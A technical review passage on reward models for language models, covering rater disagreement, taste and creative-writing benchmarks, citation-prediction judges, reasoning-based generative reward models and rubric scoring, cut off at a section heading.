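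Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 65.1%, and a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model scored 63.8%. Zhang and colleagues had trained their own models on MultiPref, so the comparison reflects differences in training data as well as size.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more general account based on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They prove that, with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here it is the probability that a rater prefers a response to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives and the hidden context.

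Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information low, even though it matters a lot to the minority who need it. The Borda count depends mostly on how often people prefer a response and little on how much they care.

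To test whether a model could detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, and the reward model was not told which. The researchers trained models that output a distribution of scores and calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text itself explains. The r² values in the table come from a mean-and-variance model, and the accuracies from a standard reward model:

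| Training labels | r² | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 0.53 | 68.2% |

The fall in r² shows that the model detected the conflict without explicit information about it. Mixing the two criteria also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 4.4 points, even though the mixed dataset was larger. The mean-and-variance model trained on the mixed data scored 68.4%, recovering almost none of the loss.

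The distributions did prove useful for safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared safe responses with harmful ones produced by jailbreak prompts. When they ranked responses by the average of each distribution, one version of the model scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time. Ranking by a pessimistic estimate from each distribution reduced this to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

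### Reward models that know who is rating

A model can exceed the limit q only with information about the person whose choice it is predicting. The limit then becomes that person's own consistency instead of q. It would rise from 70% to 100% for the divided crowd but stay at 70% for the careless crowd, because nobody's slips are predictable. Reward models conditioned on the rater can therefore be used to test which kind of disagreement a dataset contains.

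In medical research, *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that the usual level of agreement between specialists did not limit the accuracy of models that sorted brain recordings into normal and abnormal on one widely used dataset. A single team had labelled the dataset, so the models could learn that team's judgment.

The InstructGPT researchers found a smaller effect of the same sort. They split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, leaving out a different one each time. The models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out. The models had no information about who gave each label, so the 2.8-point difference reflects training on a group's preferences. Giving the models information about the individual labeller could increase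 accuracy further.

Much of the recent work uses PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 that links each rating to a participant. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes how participants first wrote about themselves and what they wanted from an AI, then rated the importance of eight qualities, such as being factual, from 0 to 100. After that, they talked to language models and rated the responses. Researchers can therefore check whether a participant's stated priorities, or their ratings in one conversation, help predict their ratings in another.

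In *PEBS* (2026), a baseline 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on pooled PRISM preferences reached 64.0% accuracy on people it had not seen, about three points more than a 0.5-billion-parameter model. If *q* were 0.70, that gain would correspond to a rise in *a* from about 78% to 85%, so a modest gain on a taste test can reflect a larger improvement in *a*.

*PEBS* then fitted a separate correction to the reward model's scores for each of 1,394 participants, all of whom had rated at least six responses. Shifting or stretching one person's scores can make the predicted probabilities more realistic and lower the loss, but it can't raise accuracy because it doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. To raise accuracy, the model has to learn how preferences differ between people, such as one person liking brief answers and another liking long ones.

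Chatbot Arena is less suited to this work because most visitors vote only a few times. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) started with 33,000 Arena conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. It kept users with at least five preference pairs, then selected requests where personal preferences might matter and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. This left 131 Arena users, about 1% of the original number, along with 723 users from PRISM.

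*P-GenRM* (2026) uses these two test sets for a generative reward model that writes an evaluation tailored to the user before it gives a score. The paper claims strong performance but notes that writing the evaluation may make the model slower than a scalar one. Any gain on these test sets is likely to overstate the benefit for ordinary Arena votes, because the filters select the pairs where knowing the user should help most. Many Arena visitors also vote only once, so a model can't tailor its judgment to them.

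### What a ceiling can't explain

Noisy labels shrink the gains on a taste test but don't erase them. The 4-point gain in the bakery example is far more than chance is likely to produce on a test as large as PPE's set of Arena votes. Loss would still fall, though the drop might be hard to see on a plot. But on the taste tests in *WorldPM*, loss levelled off or went up.

The plateau also seems to lie below the ceiling, which must be at least as high as the best score any model has reached. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI trained reward models on many public preference datasets, one at a time, and tested them all on PPE. The model trained on about 100,000 Arena votes matched 69.4% of the test votes, compared with 64.4% for one trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. In *WorldPM*, the 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs matched 62.8%. Unless the Arena training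 and test votes overlap, the ceiling is at least six points above the *WorldPM* model's score, and disagreement between raters can't account for that gap.

Noisy labels are an even less likely explanation for the HelpSteer2 results. Its labels were filtered, so its accuracy ceiling should be well above Chatbot Arena's. If noisy labels were the main problem, loss should have fallen on HelpSteer2 even as it stalled on the Arena votes, but it was flat on both. Most scalar reward models also do poorly on WritingPreferenceBench, a creative-writing test with similarly filtered labels.

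GPT-4 alone chose the labels in RMB, so differences between people can't add noise to them. But GPT-4 can contradict itself. In the 2023 study, it gave the same verdict on two very similar answers only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped their order. RMB's accuracy ceiling is therefore below 100%. Still, its labels evidently contain a good deal that a reward model can learn, since the 72B WorldPM model, after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, matched 81.7% of the helpfulness labels with style control.

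The accuracy ceiling set by rater disagreement also can't make loss rise by itself, because the loss floor stays fixed while the model trains. Growing overconfidence could make loss rise, but the style-control comparison in *WorldPM* corrects for margins that are too wide overall, and the loss still didn't fall with more data.

The arithmetic also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the rater's, which fails when raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on a tenth of the pairs in a test, nearly every rater wrongly prefers a polished answer that contains an error. Agreement on those pairs is close to 100%, so the label ceiling looks high. A reward model that prefers the same answers is marked correct, and one that learns to detect the errors can lose up to ten percentage points of measured accuracy. Measuring how often raters agree would not reveal this, because they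 agree on the wrong answer.

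## Tests of taste with correctness held equal

Ordinary preference tests can't isolate taste, because the response people prefer is often also the more accurate one, and a label doesn't show whether taste or accuracy decided the choice.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't separate error detection from taste. If errors decide the label in 40% of a test's pairs and taste decides the other 60%, a reward model that catches 95% of the errors and guesses on taste scores 68%. A model that catches 75% of the errors and gets about 63% of the taste pairs right also scores 68%. Training that improves only error detection would raise either model's score and could be mistaken for better taste.

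A test of taste alone needs pairs in which both responses are equally correct. Researchers have tried to get such pairs by filtering out errors and by using short stories, where there is little to get wrong.

### Writing pairs with the errors filtered out

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, October 2025, revised January 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark that relies on filtering. ByteDance's Seed team and the open-source research community M-A-P built it. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in 51 categories, from fantasy and poetry to slogans and product manuals. Two writing instructors drafted the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every prompt.

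An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for factual inconsistencies, clear failures to follow the prompt, or grammar bad enough to hinder understanding. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative enough to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic, and a 0 fundamentally flawed or off-topic. Ying and colleagues kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair had no confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

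The agreement rule can exclude a pair only if at least one annotator gives the two responses equal scores. Otherwise, at least two of the three must prefer the same response, even if all of them choose at random. The score gap is a stricter requirement. Ying and colleagues don't specify whether it is a gap between average scores. If it is, a pair with one annotator dissenting by a point passes only if the other two favour the winner by at least four points combined.

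The filter probably left some differences in correctness. The annotators' guidelines list awkward wording and misplaced technical terms as reasons for a score of 1, the median score of the losing Chinese responses. Product manuals and experiment reports can also contain mistakes that an automatic filter misses.

The pairs aren't closely matched for length either. In English, the standard deviation of length is 1,802 for the preferred responses and 593 for the rejected ones. The standard deviation of the difference within pairs must then be at least 1,209 (1,802 − 593), so the two responses can't be about equally long in every pair. Ying and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that creative writing is more varied than mediocre writing. They may be right, but length can still affect a model's choices on this test.

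### What the WritingPreferenceBench scores support

Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models, none of which had trained on these annotators' preferences. The RM-R1 models are generative and write out their reasoning before they choose. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
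| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The scalar reward models averaged 52.7% across the two languages. Fourteen zero-shot judges, general-purpose language models not specially trained for the task, averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues call both figures statistically indistinguishable from chance and conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors.

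At least one of the scalar models, RM-Mistral-7B, did better than chance. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would give 50% with a standard error of 1.4 points, and the model's 62.6% is almost nine standard errors above that. A single model that scored 52.7% on all 1,800 pairs would also be 2.3 standard errors above 50%. The average also includes AceMath-7B, which its developers built to grade mathematics.

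Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, and attribute the gap to the lack of errors in their writing pairs. But the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, raters and models tested. A cleaner experiment would be to put errors back into the same pairs and measure how much accuracy rises.

The paper's claim that a 27B model does no better than 8B models has even weaker support. The 27B Skywork model's English results match AceMath-7B's in seven of eight genres, in the average and in the spread between genres. Only the scores for functional documents differ, at 49.0% and 48.0%. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to produce such similar results, so one row is probably a copying error. The duplicate is present in the January 2026 revision. Leaving out AceMath-7B and the doubtful 27B row raises the scalar average to 54.9%. The remaining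 evidence for the size claim is a comparison on 600 Chinese pairs, where the 27B model scored 51.2% and Skywork's 8B model scored 52.0%. Those two have different base models, Gemma and Llama.

The only comparison within one model family gave the opposite result. Going from 7B to 14B raised the accuracy of RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen by 5.7 points in English and 12.3 in Chinese, both more than chance would easily produce. The standard deviation across genres fell from 7.2 to 5.5 points in English but rose from 9.8 to 13.2 in Chinese. Ying and colleagues say the larger model was steadier across genres, but they compare its English figure of 5.5 with the smaller model's Chinese figure of 9.8.

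The most prominent result, 81.8%, comes from one 7B model. The other two generative models did no better in English than the best scalar one, so written reasoning alone can't explain it. The figure may also be unreliable. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports only 59.8% for the same reward model on WritingPreferenceBench. That is lower than its original scores in both English and Chinese, so a different mix of the two languages can't explain the gap. The best reward model in the later paper reached 63.2%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the low 60s is a safer estimate of what reward models can score on this test without training on similar labels.

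Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varies by genre. On Chinese poetry, AceMath-7B scored 18.2% and the 27B Skywork model scored 81.8%. Those percentages correspond to 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, and nearly all the other Chinese poetry scores are also multiples of one eleventh. The genre therefore seems to have about 11 pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 per category in each language. With 11 pairs, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 15 percentage points, and a table with hundreds of such cells will contain some extreme values by chance.

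The zero-shot judges scored from 42.0%, for OpenAI's o3 in Chinese, to 68.7%, for ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro in English. A score of 42% on 600 pairs is nearly four standard errors below chance. A judge with no sense of style would score about 50%, so o3 more likely had a consistent preference that the annotators didn't share.

Ying and colleagues asked the judges to choose on creativity, style and emotional resonance, and that wording may partly explain the low scores. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah (2026) followed two families of 7B models through post-training and used each version to judge short stories. Every version passed a basic competence check when asked which story was better, but when asked which was "more creative", the post-trained versions no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. Post-training also made them more sensitive to a story's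 length and to which story came first. Larger judges such as o3 may not share these weaknesses, but a low score on one wording of the question is not good evidence that a model can't recognise better writing.

### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

WritingPreferenceBench tests reward models on preferences they never trained on. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models whose training labels concern taste too. It uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others reply with stories. The forum's votes provide the labels for 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. All the test stories date from 2023 or later, and all the training stories are from before 2023.

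Fein and colleagues put much of their work into removing other reasons for a story to win. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the later story had more votes. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until always picking the longer story would be right only half the time.

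Fiction has few facts to check, and obvious mistakes don't seem to decide these pairs. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of them, the losing stories did not generally have bad grammar or lack coherence. Many felt dry or had hard-to-follow plots. The winners often had a twist or a surprising joke.

Training on these votes made a large difference. The best scalar reward model, an 8B Llama, agreed with 78% of the test labels, as did generative reward models that gave only a verdict. An 8B Llama acting as a zero-shot judge agreed with 58%, and the best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with 73%. The 20-point gap between the two Llamas is far larger than any effect that model size or training data had on predicting Chatbot Arena votes in *WorldPM*.

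Model size mattered less once a model had trained on the votes. Verdict-only generative models did not improve significantly with size, and Fein and colleagues suggest that a model of 1 or 1.5 billion parameters would do about as well as one of 7 or 8 billion. Among scalar models, accuracy depended heavily on the base model's family, especially at small sizes. Models that wrote out their reasoning improved steadily with size, but they started at lower accuracy and ended at 72% to 74%. Written reasoning lowered accuracy here, the opposite of what Ying and colleagues inferred from their best model.

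Raychev and colleagues trained a 32B judge on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it scored only one point higher on held-out votes than the 8B model did on the test set. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the base models and the held-out pairs differ. Still, a judge four times as large would presumably have done much better if size were what limited accuracy on these stories.

The choice of training pairs mattered more than their number. Fein and colleagues trained a 1B Llama on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, and its accuracy levelled off at 65%. When they used 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but were not balanced for length, accuracy levelled off at 70% and the model strongly preferred longer stories. The 43,827 curated pairs gave higher accuracy than either larger set.

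This is relevant to the plateau in *WorldPM*, where Wang and colleagues drew pairs of forum answers at random and describe no correction for time or length. Some of their 15 million labels may therefore reflect which answer was posted first. A reward model isn't given the posting time, but if early answers tend to be shorter or less thorough than late ones, it will learn to prefer those traits. More pairs of the same sort would only reinforce that preference.

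### How well votes measure taste

A story's vote total pools many readers' judgments, so it is steadier than the single vote behind each Chatbot Arena label and leaves reward models more room to improve before they reach the label ceiling. It also reflects what one community rewards. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people upvote partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A reward model trained on r/WritingPrompts may learn to favor punchlines because they win votes there, though they might not suit a poetry magazine.

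To test whether the learned preferences carry over to other readers, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Their 8B reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers in the US and UK compared the two. Each pair was judged by 10 to 13 people. The workers preferred the model's best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at the same task.

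So the preferences carry over, but weakly. The two stories were the highest- and lowest-scored of 64, so readers should have preferred the first by a wide margin if the scores tracked their taste well. The stories may have been too alike for that, since only two language models wrote them, and the crowd workers surely disagreed with one another. In any case, 78% agreement with votes on human stories does not reliably show how well a reward model will rank stories by a language model, which is what reward models are usually used for.

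In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, covering fiction, humour, journalism, law, academic papers, mathematics and code. For fiction, the dataset combines Reddit upvotes with followers, book deals, magazine selections and awards. The researchers also looked for signals from outside the text, such as the time of day someone posted it, so that a model would get no credit for learning them.

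They then compared how well three sets of models predicted the judgments. The first used only measurements that a program can compute, the second added criteria that a language model can apply from a written description, and the third was trained directly on the texts and labels. In all seven fields, direct training captured part of the preference that the measurements and criteria missed. Measurements and criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in mathematics, code, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in creative writing and peer review. Community votes were harder to reduce to criteria than the choices of editors and prize juries.

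Direct training on votes can therefore teach a model regularities that nobody has managed to write down. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that these regularities amount to taste, only that they ruled out several other explanations. Their trained models all use the same 8B Llama base, so the results don't show the effect of model size. The results do complicate the division between correctness and taste, since even in mathematics and software engineering, the written criteria did not capture between 8% and 28% of the predictable preference, depending on the task.

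### Scientific taste at five model sizes

The clearest evidence that reward models improve with scale on a judgment without an answer key comes from science. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained generative judges to read the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predict which has more citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers, matching the papers in each pair by field and publication time. The judges write out their reasoning and are rewarded for picking the more-cited paper.

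The table shows the accuracy of the trained judges from the Qwen2.5 family, which *WorldPM* also used. The last column uses reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference instead of citations. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right paper in both display orders, so guessing independently in each order would score 25%.

| Parameters | Main citation test | Papers from 2025 | ICLR review scores |
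|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61.9% | 66.3% | 73.7% |
| 3 billion | 72.8% | 65.9% | 78.4% |
| 7 billion | 76.6% | 68.8% | 78.2% |
| 14 billion | 79.9% | 72.5% | 85.4% |
| 32 billion | 81.5% | 73.9% | 84.8% |

More training data also helped. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, going from 58.1% to 77.3% over training for a 4B Qwen3 model and from 69.7% to 82.7% for a 30B one. There was no early plateau like the one in *WorldPM*.

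Part of the size effect comes from position bias. Before training, the 1.5B model scored 5.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been choosing mostly by the order of the papers. The untrained 32B model scored 63.5%. Small judges therefore had to learn to ignore the order before they could compare the papers themselves, and some of the remaining gap between small and large judges may come from the same bias.

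Memorization could also favour the larger models. The main test uses papers published through 2024, and a larger model is more likely to have learned in pretraining which of them became famous. The Qwen2.5 models came out before any of the 2025 papers, and on those papers the accuracy gap between the smallest and largest judges shrinks from 19.6 points to 7.6. Noisier labels may account for some of that reduction, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. Accuracy still rises with model size on the 2025 papers, which none of the judges could have seen.

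Tong and colleagues checked for other shortcuts. They matched one set of pairs by author and institution and another by topic. Training still raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 points. They also trained judges only on computer-science papers and tested them on mathematics papers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% at 1.5B parameters to 87.3% at 32B, so the larger models were not just learning what is fashionable in one field.

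As in LitBench, the choice of base model can matter more than size. After training, an 8B Llama model scored 57.9% on the main test, nearly 19 points below the 7B Qwen2.5 model and also below the 1.5B one.

These results measure taste only to the extent that citations do. Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and call citations an imperfect signal of it. Researchers cite papers because the results are right, because a method is useful or because a topic is growing, so these pairs don't hold correctness equal. Predicting citations also draws on knowledge of the field, which larger models have more of. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without training on the citation pairs, matching the trained 32B judge. The result looks more like the gains on MMLU-Pro than like better judgment of prose.

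For fiction, there is strong evidence that more labels help when one judge supplies all of them. Raychev and colleagues tested a 4B judge at intervals as it learned to predict the verdicts of their 32B model. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 64.5% after 100 training steps, 71.5% after 200 and 82.3% after 300. At 16 prompts a step, the 300 steps used about 4,800 comparisons. However, most of what the 4B judge learned may be the 32B model's habits.

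These studies make it unlikely that taste scores stay flat for reward models in general. An 8B model gained about 20 points when Fein and colleagues trained it on votes from the readers whose taste the test measured, and models that judge scientific papers kept improving with more data. The evidence that larger models do better is narrower. It is good for citations, where knowledge helps, and for the RM-R1 models on WritingPreferenceBench. But on LitBench, the closest of these tests to pure taste, small models that gave only a verdict did about as well as models several times larger.

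## Reasoning, rubrics and reference answers as alternatives to a larger model

Developers can also change how a reward model reaches its judgments without changing its size. They can have it write an analysis before its verdict, give it a list of criteria (a rubric), or show it an example of a good response.

| Method | What the reward model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A prompt and the responses | A written analysis, then a verdict or scores |
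| Rubric | A prompt, one or more responses and a list of criteria | Verdicts based on the criteria, often combined into one score |
| Reference answer | A prompt, a response and an example of a good response | A score for how close the response is to the example |

Some systems combine these methods, for example by having the reward model write its own rubric as part of its analysis.

### Writing an analysis before the verdict

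In the driving example, a generative reward model can calculate the average speed before it rejects the response that gives 50 km/h. A birthday message has no correct answer to calculate, so the model can only name qualities such as warmth or wit and judge which message has more of them.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds this difference into its reward model's instructions. The model first classifies each prompt as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem and compares both responses with its solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and compares the responses on each one.

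In one example, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and rejected a tidy list because some of its symptoms aren't typical of the disease. A version trained without example analyses judged the same list favorably for being clear and comprehensive.

In training, the model first learns to imitate about 8,700 analyses by stronger language models such as OpenAI's o3. It then goes through reinforcement learning on about 64,000 preference pairs, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The quality of the analysis has no direct effect on the reward. A second set of RM-R1 models skips the imitation stage and starts from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples, mainly to improve their reasoning.

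The table compares four RM-R1 models with two scalar ones. The first three columns of scores come from RM-Bench, where the chat pairs contain planted factual errors. The last column shows agreement with GPT-4's choices on RMB's helpfulness pairs.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Chat | RMB helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM, 7B, scalar | 60.2 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 81.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B, scalar | 65.6 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 79.8 |
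| RM-R1, 7B, ordinary base | 67.0 | 54.6 | 66.6 | 74.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B, ordinary base | 80.2 | 66.8 | 75.3 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1, 7B, reasoning base | 83.9 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| RM-R1, 32B, reasoning base | 91.8 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 78.2 |

On mathematics, the 7B model with the reasoning base beat the 70B scalar model by 18 points, so reasoning more than made up for the tenfold difference in size. But on RMB's helpfulness pairs, the same 7B model scored 16 points below Eurus-RM, a scalar model of the same size. Even the 32B RM-R1 models scored below Eurus-RM on those pairs.

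These models also differ in their training data. For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a 32B model on the same data to give only a verdict. Adding reasoning raised accuracy from 90.9% to 91.4% on RewardBench, from 75.4% to 79.1% on RM-Bench and from 65.9% to 73.0% on RMB. The largest gain was on RMB, which tests both taste and harmlessness, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. A reward model that writes a rubric first also follows much the same procedure GPT-4 used to label RMB, so it may agree more often with GPT-4 without agreeing more often with people.

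Reasoning also doesn't remove the benefit of size. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones improved more. From 14B to 32B, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 4.8 points in mathematics and 6.2 in code, and fell by 0.3 in chat. Results for creative writing conflict. An RM-R1 model had the top score on WritingPreferenceBench, but a later test failed to reproduce it, and written reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench.

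### Covering many criteria or checking one answer

An analysis can be long because it considers many qualities (breadth) or because it examines one closely (depth). *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether taste needs breadth and correctness needs depth.

They had DeepSeek-V3 write ordinary analyses of preference pairs, then split each analysis into units. Each unit has a principle such as clarity, a judgment of the two responses on that principle, and the response that the judgment favours. To make a broad analysis, they merged the units from at least two independently written analyses, removed duplicates and dropped the rarest principles. To make a deep one, they had the language model solve the user's problem first, then use that solution to judge the responses again on one to three principles.

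An 8B Qwen3 model, called Mix-GRM, learned from 9,000 of these analyses, with broad ones for preference pairs and deep ones for correctness pairs. It then went through reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions on only broad, only deep or ordinary analyses. The table shows each version's accuracy before and after reinforcement learning (RL), averaged over five benchmarks:

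| Analyses used in training | Preference, before RL | Correctness, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Broad and deep (Mix-GRM) | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, broad analyses helped with preference and hurt correctness, while deep ones did the reverse, which fit the theory. After training, the deep version matched the broad one on preference and beat it by 6.2 points on correctness. The final results therefore support using depth for correctness but give little reason to prefer breadth for taste.

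The preference group is also less subjective than its name suggests, because it includes RM-Bench's planted factual errors and tests of following explicit instructions, both checkable by this report's definition. Most of Mix-GRM's final lead on preference over the broad and deep versions comes from RewardBench 2, where it scored 37.5% on precise instruction following, compared with 28.8% for the broad version and 26.3% for the deep one.

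Chatbot Arena votes are a better test of taste. After reinforcement learning, the four versions agreed with between 65.8% and 66.0% of them. The type of analysis made a difference of up to 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.2 on these votes. Reinforcement learning itself raised agreement with the votes by 1.5 to 3.9 points. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, the broad version finished 3.8 points ahead of the deep one, but the ordinary version had scored higher than either before reinforcement learning.

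One of the paper's examples shows how a gain on preference can come from a quality that can be checked without taste, in this case the language of the response. A user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one response is in English and the other in Japanese. The deep analysis focused on historical detail and chose the English response, while the broad analysis took language into account and chose the Japanese one.

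In the opposite example, a chemistry question, the broad analysis rated a longer response with a wrong answer higher because it covered more options. The deep analysis solved the problem and chose correctly.

Accuracy rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of merged analyses from one to four. But keeping only the ten most common principles worked better than keeping them all, which suggests that rare principles were mostly noise. Removing them makes sense when predicting a crowd's choice, but a rare principle may be the one that matters to a particular user, and removing it pushes the reward model towards the usual view.

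Mix-GRM also learned when to use each kind of reasoning. After the imitation stage, it chose the intended kind on 73% of test prompts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 95%, although the reward didn't depend on the choice. The broad, deep and mixed versions averaged between 702 and 824 tokens per analysis, so length is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

### Sampling several judgments

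A generative reward model can give different verdicts on the same responses, so developers can collect several and combine them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which was designed for this. It writes principles for judging the responses, then critiques each response against them and scores it from 1 to 10. It repeats this up to 32 times and adds up each response's scores. It can also use a second reward model, called a meta reward model, to rate the judgments and discard the worse half.

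Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar model that had the same 27B base model and, as far as the formats allowed, the same training data:

| Reward model | Arena votes (PPE) | Correctness (PPE) | RewardBench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 68.3 | 66.7 | 81.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 64.7 | 59.8 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 65.3 | 60.4 | 88.5 | 69.0 |
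| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 judgments | 67.2 | 63.2 | 90.4 | 70.3 |

Using 32 judgments added only 0.6 points on both Arena votes and correctness. If each judgment had a 65% chance of matching the label and the errors were independent, a majority of 31 judgments would match it about 95% of the time. The gain is small because the judgments tend to fail on the same pairs. Repeating a judgment can correct random errors, but it can't correct a preference that all the judgments share or predict a label that reflects one voter's unusual choice.

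Discarding the worse half helped more, adding 1.9 points on Arena votes and 2.8 on correctness. The meta reward model is a scalar model, so part of this gain may come from abilities the generative model lacks. The original scalar model still did better on both halves of PPE, but much worse on RewardBench and RMB.

Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models can learn hidden features of correct reasoning, while generative ones need stronger reasoning to examine a response thoroughly. This could explain why DeepSeek-GRM trails its scalar counterpart on correctness while the RM-R1 models beat many scalar ones. RM-R1 solves the problem before judging, which DeepSeek-GRM's procedure doesn't require.

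They also report that 32 judgments from the 27B model performed about as well on RewardBench as a single judgment from a 671B model. This comparison favours the smaller model, because the models above 27B were trained on less data and without reinforcement learning. It is also weak evidence about taste, since most of RewardBench tests reasoning and safety.

### Turning a judgment into a rubric

A rubric divides an overall judgment into smaller ones. *RUBRIC-ARROW*, a 2026 paper on rubric-based reward models, uses a common formula for combining them. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and aₖ is 1 when the response meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

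$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a user asks for a first-person story of at most 300 words about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, with a surprise ending. Story A is competent but flat. Story B is much livelier and 12 words too long. An invented rubric might score them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | How to judge it | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 300 words | 3 | Count the words | 1 | 0 |
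| Uses the first person | 2 | Read the text | 1 | 1 |
| Takes place on the keeper's last night | 2 | Read the text | 1 | 1 |
| Has an ending that changes how an earlier detail reads | 2 | Interpret the story | 1 | 1 |
| Uses vivid language | 1 | Taste | 0 | 1 |

Story A scores 0.9 and Story B scores 0.7. If vivid language had a weight of 4 instead of 1, Story B would win by 0.77 to 0.69. The rubric makes most of the judgment easier to check, but whether vivid language can make up for 12 extra words is still a matter of taste, and the person who sets the weights decides it in advance.

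Even checkable criteria need a suitable method of checking. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that complex instructions can combine mechanical limits, such as a word count, with subjective qualities, such as vividness, and that existing judges often assess both just by reading the response. It proposes giving judges tools.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check any criterion whose relevant content it can extract and compare with a known target. The rubric writer may not count a complex judgment as machine-checked just because it is worded as a yes-or-no statement, so a language model would still have to judge whether a response "uses vivid language."

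### How well rubrics work

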